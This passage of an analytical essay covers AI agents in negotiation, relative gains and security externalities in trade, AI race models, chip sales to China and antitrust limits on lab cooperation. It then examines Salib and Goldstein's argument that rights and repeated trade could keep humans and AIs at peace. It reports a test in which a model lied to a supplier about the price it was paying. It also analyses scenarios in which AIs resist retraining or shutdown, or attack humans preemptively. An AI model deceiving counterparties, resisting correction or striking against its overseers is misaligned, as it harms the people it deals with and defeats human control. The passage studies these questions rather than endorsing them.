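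The 2024 experiment had suggested the opposite. All the models got similar prices as sellers, but one did clearly better than the others as a buyer. So the advantage of a role probably depends on the details of the negotiation, such as who names a price first and what each side knows about the other's limits.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tested models in several kinds of markets and found no consistently strong link between a model's size and its bargaining performance. The kind of market mattered a great deal. When the seller had a monopoly, prices were higher and the two sides had more trouble reaching agreement, so even a good agent can't do much for a buyer who has no other seller to choose.

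A weak agent may also reduce the total gains that the two sides can share. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied contracts between firms in a supply chain, where each side had private information. When the seller made the first offer, the agents agreed in 99.4 percent of cases and realised 96.1 percent of the possible gains. But they took about three rounds, twice as many as a theoretical benchmark of rational bargainers. After accounting for the delay, only 65.8 percent of the gains remained, compared with 92.9 percent for the benchmark. Model tier clearly affected how often the agents agreed, how long they took and how much they gained before accounting for delay.

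An agent can also get a better price by lying. In one of Andon Labs' tests, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had tried and failed to get from its current supplier. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. Both sides agreed to the deal, but the supplier might have insisted on a higher price if it had known the truth.

How long a user keeps the advantage of a stronger agent depends partly on how much other people would have to pay for an equally good one. In Andon Labs' single-player test, which includes bargaining with suppliers, GPT-6 Astra made an average of $15,515 in a simulated year and cost $810 to run, while GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 and cost $104.

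## Trade between rivals in an arms race

A buyer who always gets the better price from a seller has more to spend when the two later want the same building. If the buyer and seller are countries that may one day fight, the extra money can go into weapons, so a deal can make both countries richer but leave one of them less safe.

### Gaining less than a rival

Suppose Norland has an economy of 100 units and its rival, Sudland, has one of 80. A trade agreement would add 10 to Norland's economy and 20 to Sudland's. Both would be richer, but Norland's share of their combined wealth would fall from 55.6 to 52.4 percent. Norland's government would sign if it cared only about prosperity, but it might refuse if it expected a war and thought the richer side would win.

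What each side gains by itself is its absolute gain. Relative gains are what one side gains compared with the other. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that other scholars expected too much cooperation between states because they overlooked relative gains. Grieco belongs to the realist school, which stresses that no authority stands above states to protect them. Today's trading partner may be tomorrow's enemy, so a state may turn down a profitable deal if its partner would profit more. Grieco put this into a formula for what a deal is worth to a state:

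*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much the state minds falling behind. The agreement is worth 10 − 10*k* to Norland, so it signs if *k* is less than 1 and refuses if *k* is greater. Grieco expected *k* to be higher when the partner was an old adversary than when it was an old ally.

Even bitter rivals can make a deal under this formula. If Sudland handed over 5 of its 20, each side would gain 15, and the agreement would be worth 15 to both whatever their *k*. Concern about relative gains should therefore make governments haggle over the division more often than it makes them refuse to trade. It is a bigger obstacle when nobody can measure the gains in advance, such as what Sudland's engineers might learn from Norland's machines, or when both governments judge a deal by their share of the total. With a 15–15 split,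 Norland's share still falls, to 54.8 percent. The two shares always add up to 100 percent, so all trade is zero-sum for governments that care only about their share.

Duncan Snidal replied that the concern fades when there are many states. If the example included two bystanders, each with 80 units and no part in the agreement, Norland's share of the four countries' wealth would rise slightly, from 29.4 to 29.7 percent, even though Sudland gains twice as much. Norland loses relative to Sudland but gains more relative to the bystanders, whose shares drop from 23.5 to 21.6 percent each. A country that refuses such deals risks becoming a bystander itself, as Cedar did. With only one bystander, however, Norland's share would still fall.

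In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, by Grieco, Powell and Snidal, Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument instead of answering it, and Snidal offers a further proof that doesn't use them. But Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns*, contends that the result still depends on two inaccurate assumptions. The example above also has a weakness, because it counts every country as an equal threat. If the bystanders are peaceful islands, outgrowing them doesn't make Norland safer, and Sudland is again its only concern.

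Powell (1991) argues in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* that a state's concern about relative gains comes from its circumstances. The states in the model want only absolute gains, but they care about relative gains when a partner could use its new strength to attack. When states would lose too much by fighting to consider it, this concern disappears and cooperation becomes possible.

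For example, suppose Sudland could attack Norland for territory worth 30, and its chance of winning equals its share of the two countries' wealth. An attack would win Sudland territory worth 13.3 on average before the trade agreement and 14.3 after it. If a war would cost Sudland 20, it won't attack either way, and Norland can safely take its profit of 10 from the trade. If a war would cost Sudland 14, the agreement makes attacking worthwhile. Norland would then lose 14.3 on average, plus its own war costs, after gaining only 10 from the trade.

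### Trade that pays for weapons

Trade in civilian goods can also strengthen a rival's military. If Sudland buys cheap wheat from Norland, some of Sudland's farm workers can build tanks instead. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield, in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), call this effect of trade on military power a security externality. The exporter in Norland is paid for the wheat, but all of Norland faces a better-armed Sudland. Left to themselves, private traders will therefore sell more to a rival than is good for their country.

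The effect reverses between allies, since a richer ally is a stronger ally. Gowa and Mansfield therefore expected more open trade within alliances than across them, especially when two great powers dominate the world and allies have little chance to change sides. Data on 80 years of trade between major powers, starting in 1905, supported both predictions. But Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether allies trade more.

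### Does trade prevent war?

Trade also gives both sides something to lose. John Oneal and Bruce Russett tested whether this makes conflict less likely in a series of studies, including *The Kantian Peace* (1999), which covers pairs of countries from 1885 to 1992. They measured the trade between two countries as a share of each one's economy, and used the figure for the less dependent country because it has less reason to show restraint. Pairs with a higher figure had fewer military disputes, ranging from threats of force to full-scale war. The pattern remained after they accounted for democracy, alliances, distance and the balance of power.

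Katherine Barbieri found the opposite in *Economic Interdependence* (1996), that close trading ties made disputes more likely between 1870 and 1938. Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Barbieri measured trade with a partner as a share of a country's total trade, while Oneal and Russett measured it as a share of everything the country produces. If a country trades only 4 percent of what it produces, half of it with one neighbour, its dependence on that neighbour is 50 percent by Barbieri's measure and 2 percent by Oneal and Russett's. The 2 percent seems more relevant to what a war would cost. But Barbieri and Jack Levy later found in *Sleeping with the Enemy* (1999) that wars often did little to reduce trade between the opponents. If leaders expect trade to survive a war, the prospect of losing it can't deter them.

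Even a reliable link between trade and peace might not mean that trade causes peace. Companies avoid investing in places where they expect a war, so peace may bring trade. Or both may have a common cause, such as governments that answer to consumers and so keep tariffs low and avoid expensive wars.

Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996) that leaders deciding whether to go to war care less about current trade than about the trade they expect in the future. Suppose Sudland gains 20 a year from trade but would lose 30 if Norland cut off trade after Sudland had come to depend on imports. If Sudland thinks there is a 90 percent chance that trade will continue, peace is worth 15 to it (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30). If it thinks the chance is 50 percent, peace is worth −5. A war with an expected value of −2 would be worse than peace in the first case and better in the second,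 although current trade is the same in both. Copeland's argument fits Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 after an American oil embargo.

The outbreak of war in 1914 is the hard case for the view that trade prevents war. Britain was Germany's largest export market, yet the two countries fought for four years. Copeland attributes the war to German leaders' fear of losing access to the markets and raw materials that rival empires controlled. Many historians put more weight on German fear of the growing Russian army, a concern about relative power that trade with Britain did nothing to reduce. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu, in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012), point out that the war began among countries with weaker economic ties, such as Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Alliances then drew in the big traders. On this account, trade may well have discouraged war between Britain and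 Germany, but both were also players in a larger game, and the war started between other players.

The statistics measure how often disputes happen, so they don't rule out one terrible exception and are less reassuring where a single failure would be catastrophic. The evidence favours the view that trade modestly lowers the risk of conflict when both sides expect the trade to last, but it gives little support for relying on trade alone.

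### Models of a race to build AI

AI developers can get ahead by taking fewer safety precautions as well as by putting in more effort. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0.

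A team that wins safely gets 1. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds the other's victory. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 regards the rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is 0.2 ahead. To overtake it, the trailing team must choose a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. It will do this if it values a riskier victory more than a safer defeat. The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety level enough. The highest level that works is its lead divided by the trailing team's enmity, capped at 1.

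| Lead | Trailing team's enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 60% |

A deal therefore raises the danger if it helps the trailing team catch up and reduces the danger if it makes losing matter less to that team, and many real deals do both.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can be harmful. They modeled two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If both capabilities are public, the average level falls to one third, because teams that can see they are in a close race take extreme risks.

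These percentages are not forecasts. Nobody can measure a lead or enmity on the model's scale. The model assumes that safety always slows development, but in practice customers may prefer a safer product. The modeled race also ends with a single winner, whereas real companies release one AI model after another.

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race over many rounds. Developers can work safely or unsafely, and they copy competitors who do better. Unsafe developers move faster, but a disaster may cost them everything they have won. Suppose the race is short and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast. Two unsafe rivals then collect prizes 1.5 times as often as two safe ones, so they do better as a pair if the risk of disaster is below one third. Above that, both would do better if both were safe. But a safe developer facing an unsafe one wins nothing, so unsafe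 work still spreads at any risk below about 78 percent.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps when the risk is between those two figures, but can hold back useful work when it is below one third. In their model, however, a disaster hurts only the developer who causes it. If the public would suffer too, regulation would be justified at a much lower risk.

### Selling chips to a rival's country

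Advanced AI chips are a clear example of a product with a security externality. A company in China can use them to run an online shop, to train a model that competes with American ones, or to do military work.

American policy on selling AI chips to China has changed repeatedly. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration halted exports in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later. In a later round, companies asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and covered chips by Nvidia and AMD, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000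 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some recipients were added only after the approvals.

These figures don't show how many chips arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records are marked "Approved, not shipped". *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of its licensed Hopper chips to China in its latest quarter, then stopped shipping them and left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast. In Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, says that "national security dynamics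 are making major changes in our marketplace".

Nvidia could afford to stop these sales, which made up about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for the quarter. If peace depends on how much the less dependent side would lose from ending trade, this trade gave Nvidia very little reason to protect the peace.

A sale benefits Nvidia and Tencent, but it may expose American AI developers to stronger competition and the American public to a stronger military rival, and neither group is a party to the contract. The federal government could make the seller take these groups into account by charging a fee equal to the expected harm. Instead, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), the administration allowed the Nvidia sales in exchange for a cut of the revenue. That cut rises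 with the price of the chips, whatever the buyer does with them, and it gives the government a reason to approve more sales.

The seller is not well placed to judge the harm either. *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), the House Foreign Affairs Committee's hostile account of its questioning of Nvidia's co-founder, says that Huang was unfamiliar with military uses of Nvidia's technology and deferred to the government on them. He also did not deny that smuggling had occurred, although he had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. Smuggling weakens a ban, but smugglers probably can't match the volume of open sales, so the licensing decision still matters.

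In Armstrong and colleagues' model, these sales are dangerous if they help a trailing Chinese developer catch up. Supporters of the sales reply that Chinese companies will otherwise build their own chip industry, and that buyers who depend on American chips give Washington influence over them. This influence is weaker if buyers doubt the supply will last, and a Chinese company that has seen it stop, restart and stop again within two years has a strong reason to invest in Chinese chips. The stop-start policy may therefore have given Washington less influence than steady sales would have, and less security than a steady ban.

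### Labs that depend on their competitors

Rival AI companies in the same country also trade with each other. Google develops the Gemini models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude. In March 2025 the *New York Times* reported, from court documents, that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, without voting rights or a board seat. That October, Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million of Google's AI chips, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. A month later, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. At the time, Microsoft also owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, another of Anthropic's main competitors.

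These deals make sense for both sides. Anthropic needs more computing power than it can build itself, and Google and Microsoft earn money even from customers they lose to Anthropic. A company that owns 14 percent of a rival in effect recovers 14 cents of every dollar of profit the rival takes from it. In the race model's terms, the stake lowers the company's enmity toward its rival.

Whether this arrangement makes the race safer depends on which company is ahead, because the leader's safety level depends on how much the trailing team minds losing. If Google were behind, its stake in Anthropic would make it less desperate to overtake, and Anthropic could be more careful. If Google were ahead, its stake would have no such effect, because Anthropic owns no part of Google and would have as much reason as before to cut corners. The computing power helps Anthropic in either case, so if Anthropic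 is behind, the arrangement makes the race closer without making Anthropic any less eager to win.

The deals also affect everyone else in the race. Google and Anthropic may gain on OpenAI together, just as Alder and Birch gained on Cedar. If each company makes similar deals with different partners, their relative positions may hardly change, but all of them will train larger models sooner. Users get better products, but other people benefit only if the methods for controlling the added capability keep up with it.

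A supplier that is also a competitor could raise its prices or stop deliveries at a critical moment. Anthropic has reduced this danger by buying from several suppliers, including Amazon. A contract can help too, but a supplier close to a decisive lead might be willing to break it and pay the damages. Copeland's argument applies to companies as well as countries, since a lab that expects its supplier to cut it off has more reason to rush while it still has the chips.

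### Agreeing to slow down

Rivals could also agree to restrain the race itself. In the race model, suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and the trailing team's enmity is 1. If both teams agreed to choose full safety, the leader would still win, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80 percent to zero. But the trailing team could then win by secretly lowering its safety level to just under 0.8. The agreement would therefore need a way to detect cheating. In the United States, it would also have to survive antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition.

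On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development so that safety could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four chatbot subscribers had sued the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs, who want to represent all paying subscribers in the country, argue that the public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement and that a slowdown would reduce the value of what subscribers pay for.

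The plaintiffs object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. But the companies say they can't slow down alone, and the plaintiffs themselves cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs described the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". If that description is right, telling each company to slow down alone is like advising one player in a prisoner's dilemma to cooperate whatever the other does.

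One of the companies' two possible defences in court is that they never made an agreement. Sellers who watch each other and keep their prices high usually break no law if they haven't agreed to do so, and four executives who publicly support the same idea may not have promised each other anything. But the more the companies commit to a slowdown, the weaker this defence becomes, and a slowdown without commitments probably wouldn't last.

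The other answer is that slowing down makes people safer. American courts have been unsympathetic to such arguments. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that an association can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Only Congress can make that judgement. This helps explain why Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that the companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said at a recent hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

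The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown could save the companies billions in training costs while subscribers kept paying the same monthly price. To subscribers, this would resemble the two drink sellers' agreement to charge $3. A treaty that limits missiles also restricts output and reduces arms manufacturers' sales, but people don't call the governments a cartel, because the treaty makes people on both sides safer.

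An AI slowdown can have both effects. Suppose a year's delay costs ten million subscribers $100 each, or $1 billion in total, and an AI accident would do $1 trillion of damage. The delay is well worth the cost if it lowers the chance of an accident by 0.5 percentage points, which prevents $5 billion of expected damage, but not if it lowers the chance by only 0.05 points, which prevents $500 million. In both cases the subscribers bear the cost, while most of the benefit goes to non-subscribers who aren't represented in the lawsuit. A court that looks only at the market for chatbots will count only the $1 billion loss, whichever estimate is right.

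Cooperation that doesn't slow anybody down is easier to defend. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources as ways for labs to reduce catastrophic risks together. Legal uncertainty discourages even this kind of cooperation. According to an article in Just Security, companies' lawyers can't tell whether the law allows researchers to contact their counterparts at other labs about security problems. In December 2024, according to the American Action Forum, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described conduct that was normally safe from prosecution. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) urged them to include "safe harbors", or guaranteed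 protection, for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

Several of the specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* also wanted safe harbors restored for business collaboration in general. An article in Lawfare suggests that the agencies could announce, in new guidance on AI, that they would apply the "rule of reason" to good-faith safety research. Under this rule, courts weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, rather than condemning it automatically as they do price fixing. Such guidance would protect joint testing much better than a joint slowdown, because a slowdown deliberately limits what customers can buy.

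One international agreement avoided this difficulty by leaving each company to set its own limits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set the level at which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. The plaintiffs in the September suit would find little to object to, since each company decides for itself when to stop. But a company that is falling behind can also relax its limits. A common slowdown would need firmer terms and the participation of nearly every serious competitor. Otherwise, companies outside the agreement could catch up with those inside it, and in the race model a smaller lead leaves less room for safety.

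## The argument that repeated trade keeps humans and AIs at peace

A common slowdown would need enforceable terms, and so would a promise of peace between humans and an AI strong enough to fight them. Nobody could enforce that promise, because the winner of a war would control the courts. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that humans and AIs instead make many small trades, each of which a court can enforce, until peace is worth more to both sides than victory. The trades are the inner games, and the struggle for control is the outer game.

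### Why both sides would attack

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, consider AIs that have their own goals, can anticipate what others will do, and are moderately powerful. Humans can't reliably control such an AI, but it can't be sure of winning a war against them.

Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. A company gets more value from an AI that shares 80 percent of its goals than from one that shares 40 percent, so it will replace or retrain the one that shares less. Either would stop that AI from achieving its goals, which gives it a reason to resist. If it resisted, the police and the government would help the owner, so the AI would have a reason to disable them too. Both sides would want to strike hard enough to prevent retaliation.

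Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game. "Attacking" includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, as well as violence. The humans' payoff comes first.

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans hold back** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

A successful attacker takes everything that survives, but war uses up resources, most of all when both sides attack. Whatever the other side does, each side gets more by attacking than by holding back, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides attack and end up with 2,000 between them, when they could have had 6,000 by holding back.

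The paper acknowledges that the real situation might be a different game, such as an assurance game. It uses the prisoner's dilemma partly because that game is the hardest to escape. This choice matters because the paper later argues that giving AIs rights can't make war more likely, since war is practically certain without those rights. That argument would fail if peace were already possible without rights.

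### Why threats and kindness are not enough

Threatening to punish a violent AI would do little, since it already expects humans to shut it down. Humans could instead promise not to delete or reprogram AIs while still making them work mostly for human purposes. In Salib and Goldstein's version of this arrangement, the AI gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by rebelling, and humans prefer 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

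This peace is fragile. If a successful attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI would still need at least 1,000 to obey, and humans would still need at least 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone. No split of the 3,999 would satisfy both, because together they would need 4,000. The promise is also hard to believe, because everything it gives the AI comes out of the humans' share, so humans would always gain by breaking it.

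### Many small contracts

Ordinary trade can be a prisoner's dilemma too. In the article's example, a buyer and a seller get 3 each if both keep their bargain and 1 each if neither does. Without a court, a party that cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. With a court, the cheat has to pay damages and legal costs, and both end up with 2, which is less than the 3 they each get from keeping the bargain.

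A court could handle the same kind of contract between a human and an AI. Humans might sell an AI computing time to use for its own purposes, and the AI might design a vaccine in return. If one side broke the contract, the courts would still be operating afterward.

Salib and Goldstein then combine the two games. In each round, each side chooses to trade or attack. An attack ends the game, while a trade gives each side 3 and lets them play again. A successful attack yields 5,000, far more than a single trade, but 1,667 trades yield 5,001. A side that expects peace to last at least that long therefore does better by keeping it. This doesn't require either side to become kinder or to give up anything it values more than what it gets in return.

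Contracts would be useless to an AI if its owner could take the proceeds, so the proposal includes a right to own property. It also includes a right to sue over torts, which are wrongs such as theft or property damage, because otherwise humans could threaten to destroy an AI that refused their terms. It does not include a right for AIs to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private, because they could use these to gain power quickly or hide how strong they were. It takes no firm position on voting.

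In the podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), Salib accepts that an AI with these rights couldn't be bound to work full time for the company that made it. Filan asks whether reputation could replace the legal rights, since most people never sue over a small purchase. Salib replies that reputation works best in small communities where people deal with each other repeatedly, and that large economies need law as well. An AI's reputation would also do little to protect it from an owner legally entitled to empty its account.

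*Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the same podcast, discusses a later blog post in which Assadi also argues for AI property rights. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies.

### How patient the players must be

The figure of 1,667 trades treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. A footnote in the article says that discounting the future would, in general, simply mean that more trades were needed. That is true only for very patient players. If δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, an endless series of trades is worth

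3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

The series of trades is worth more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.9995 the series is worth 6,000, and the total from trade exceeds the payoff from attack after 3,583 trades, so the footnote is right. At 0.999 the series is worth only 3,000, so trading never becomes worth more than attacking. In the bottle contract between Alder and Birch, a discount factor of one third was enough to deter cheating. The requirement here is far stricter because a successful attack is worth as much as 1,667 trades.

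The condition is less strict when the two sides trade more often. If they trade once a month, both must value a payoff a year away at 99.3 percent or more of the same payoff today. If they trade every day, about 80 percent is enough. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, so the frequency of trade may not be the main obstacle.

A year's trade may be easier to judge as a whole. A player who values next year's payoffs at 95 percent of this year's will keep the peace if each year's trade is worth more than 5 percent of what an attack would win. In the model, that threshold is 250 a year. It is hard to say whether real trade would reach this level, since nobody knows what a successful attack would be worth to an AI.

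The discount factor also has to include the risk that trade will stop for other reasons. Even a perfectly patient player would fall below the threshold if each trade had more than a 0.06 percent chance of being the last. In the interview, Filan points out that an AI may have a "shelf life" if companies keep developing better ones. An AI with an even chance of still trading next year would need each year's trade to be worth half of what it could win by attacking. Salib suggests that humans might have to promise not to keep replacing AIs with more capable competitors. Such a promise would be costly for the companies that build them.

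The companies would also want to be paid. Salib suggests that an AI could owe its maker 15 or 20 percent of its revenue until the investors had earned a fixed return. If this took a fifth of the AI's gain from each trade, the gain would fall from 3 to 2.4 and the threshold would rise to 0.99952. Salib acknowledges that such a charge could make war the better option if peace was only just worthwhile.

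The combined game undervalues peace in one respect. It counts only the gains from trade and leaves out the 3,000 that each side got in the first game by leaving the other alone and using its own resources. Two sides that trade peacefully can still use their own resources. If each keeps its 3,000, trade has to make up only the remaining 2,000, which takes 667 trades without discounting, or a discount factor above 0.9985 with discounting.

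Trade may also reduce what an attacker can win, because each side comes to depend on things that a war would destroy. The draft forum post *From Conflict to Coexistence* extends the original one-round game to a world where humans and AIs already depend on each other. With moderate dependence, each side gets 3,500 from peace, but an AI that attacks peaceful humans gets 4,000. The AI therefore attacks, and humans attack too if they expect this. With deep dependence, each side gets 4,000 from peace, while a successful attack gets the AI only 3,000 or humans only 2,000. Neither side then gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, even if they play only once. These numbers are illustrative, so we can't use them to work out how much dependence would be enough. But the example shows that some trade may be too little to prevent a war, which fits the modest effect of trade on war between countries.

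### Peace still needs trust

Even if trade is worth far more than 5,000, war remains possible because mutual attack is still an equilibrium. An AI that expects humans to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by continuing to trade, and the same is true for humans who expect the AI to attack. The trades have therefore turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, just as the rivalry with Cedar did for Alder and Birch.

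Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, but argue that rational players would choose peace because it is worth so much more. The size of the difference matters. If *V* is the value of peaceful trade and *p* is the chance that the other side attacks, trading is worth *V*(1 − *p*) on average, and attacking is worth 5,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000*p*. The last column below shows how high *p* can be before attacking is worth more than trading.

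| Value of peaceful trade | Discount factor per trade | Highest tolerable chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5,001 | just above 0.9994 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 0.9995 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.9997 | 83% |

Peace is possible with 1,667 undiscounted trades, but a suspicion of one in a thousand is enough to destroy it. With twice as many trades, peace can survive a great deal of distrust.

Salib and Goldstein also appeal to risk dominance. In a game like this one, the risk-dominant choice is the better bet for a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to attack or trade. Peace is risk-dominant only if it is worth more than 6,000. The article's appendix uses smaller numbers, so that three rounds of trade are enough. There, peace is worth 12, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 10, and mutual attack is worth 2. Salib and Goldstein call peace risk-dominant in this game, but it only ties with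 attacking, since both choices are worth 6 on average.

The article's main answer to the problem of trust is law. Two people who want to meet but can't talk will each go to the place where they expect the other to go, which game theorists call a focal point. The article argues that AI rights could make peace a focal point too. Even if a law changed nobody's payoffs, AIs would learn from it which strategy humans meant to follow, and millions of judges, police officers and company managers would know what to expect from each other.

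Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, before AIs could threaten anyone. Humans could make weak AIs work for nothing, so paying them would be a costly signal of good intentions. The plan's weakness is that humans could later change their minds. Salib and Goldstein say early rights wouldn't trap humanity, because people would unite to override them if AIs did something terrifying. An AI could also foresee this and, knowing that its rights depended on what humans regarded as an emergency, might act before humans could revoke them.

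Better information could also reduce mistrust. In the interview, Filan asks whether small contests, like the proxy wars between the United States and the Soviet Union, could show which side would win a real war. Salib answers that uncertainty about the winner doesn't cause war if both sides agree on the odds. War becomes more likely when their estimates differ, for example because each side knows something about its own strength that it can't prove. Both agree that thorough tests of AIs' capabilities would provide much of the same information more safely. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, public information about capability made close rivals take more risks, so openness may help prevent a war but make a race more dangerous.

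### A war that both sides can see coming

Suppose both sides know that their 2,000th trade will be the last. At that point, trading will yield 3 and attacking a peaceful opponent will yield 5,000, so both will attack. Because war is certain at the last trade, neither side has a reason to hold back at the 1,999th. The same reasoning applies to every earlier trade, so the war starts immediately.

The article accepts in a footnote that peace requires a game with no fixed end. Yet in the appendix, both sides cooperate in a game that they know will last exactly three rounds. They do so because, in the model, the payoff from an attack replaces everything the attacker earned before. After two rounds, each side has 8. A third trade would bring this to 12, while a successful attack would leave the attacker with 10, so neither side attacks.

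If the attacker could keep its 8, an attack would bring its total to 18. Both sides would then attack in the last round and, because the same reasoning carries back through the earlier rounds, in the first round too. Each would end with 2. Assuming that the attacker keeps its earlier gains seems more realistic. War might destroy some of what the two sides had gained from trade, but a vaccine would still work after the AI that designed it was gone. Past trade therefore gives neither side a reason to hold back, and peace depends on how much trade both still expect.

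In the interview, Filan describes how humans and AIs might come to expect a war. AIs may improve faster than people, so both sides may foresee a day when AIs could take what humans have. Humans would then want to strike first, and AIs would want to strike before them. Salib says people should be "medium worried" about this. Salib agrees that both sides will start a war now if they can predict one later. But a war expected in two million years would hardly affect anyone's decisions, and most people, companies and countries act as if cooperation could continue indefinitely.

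Salib's reply works only if the end of useful trade is distant or uncertain. When Salib says it must not be obvious that humans will run out of things to offer, Filan asks whether researchers should avoid studying the question, or at least avoid telling the AIs what they find. Keeping a capable AI ignorant of the answer does not seem like a reliable plan. Salib thinks humans should generally try to learn more and use the years of peace to shape what comes later.

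A gradual change in power can cause the same problem without a fixed date. Salib and Goldstein call this the "Thucydides Trap", in which the stronger side attacks a rising rival while it still can. They argue that trade avoids the trap because it creates new wealth. One of their examples helps show how much wealth trade would need to create. In it, war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 40 percent of the original total to each side, so each prefers any peaceful division that gives it more than that.

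Suppose the AI's chance of winning will later rise to 90 percent. A war would then be worth 72 percent of the total to the AI, so it would accept nothing less, and humans would be left with between 8 and 28 percent. Humans could get 40 percent by fighting today, so waiting is better for them only if trade makes the total at least 43 percent larger in the meantime, or five times as large if the AI leaves them only 8 percent. Trade might achieve this, but it might also strengthen the AI, as when Sudland bought Norland's wheat and moved its farm workers into tank factories.

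Salib and Goldstein consider this danger in the final part of their article. Rights could make things worse if a moderately powerful AI used its earnings to become so strong that it no longer feared or needed humans. Humans would then have no hope of winning a war they could have won today. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs couldn't buy weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and they would have to report how they used their computing power. Fines would depend on how useful a violation was for gaining power, since it might not have harmed anyone yet. Humans could also prepare ways to shut AIs down, or to destroy advanced chip production in an emergency. These measures wouldn't have to work every time, because even a moderate chance of success would make war less attractive to AIs.

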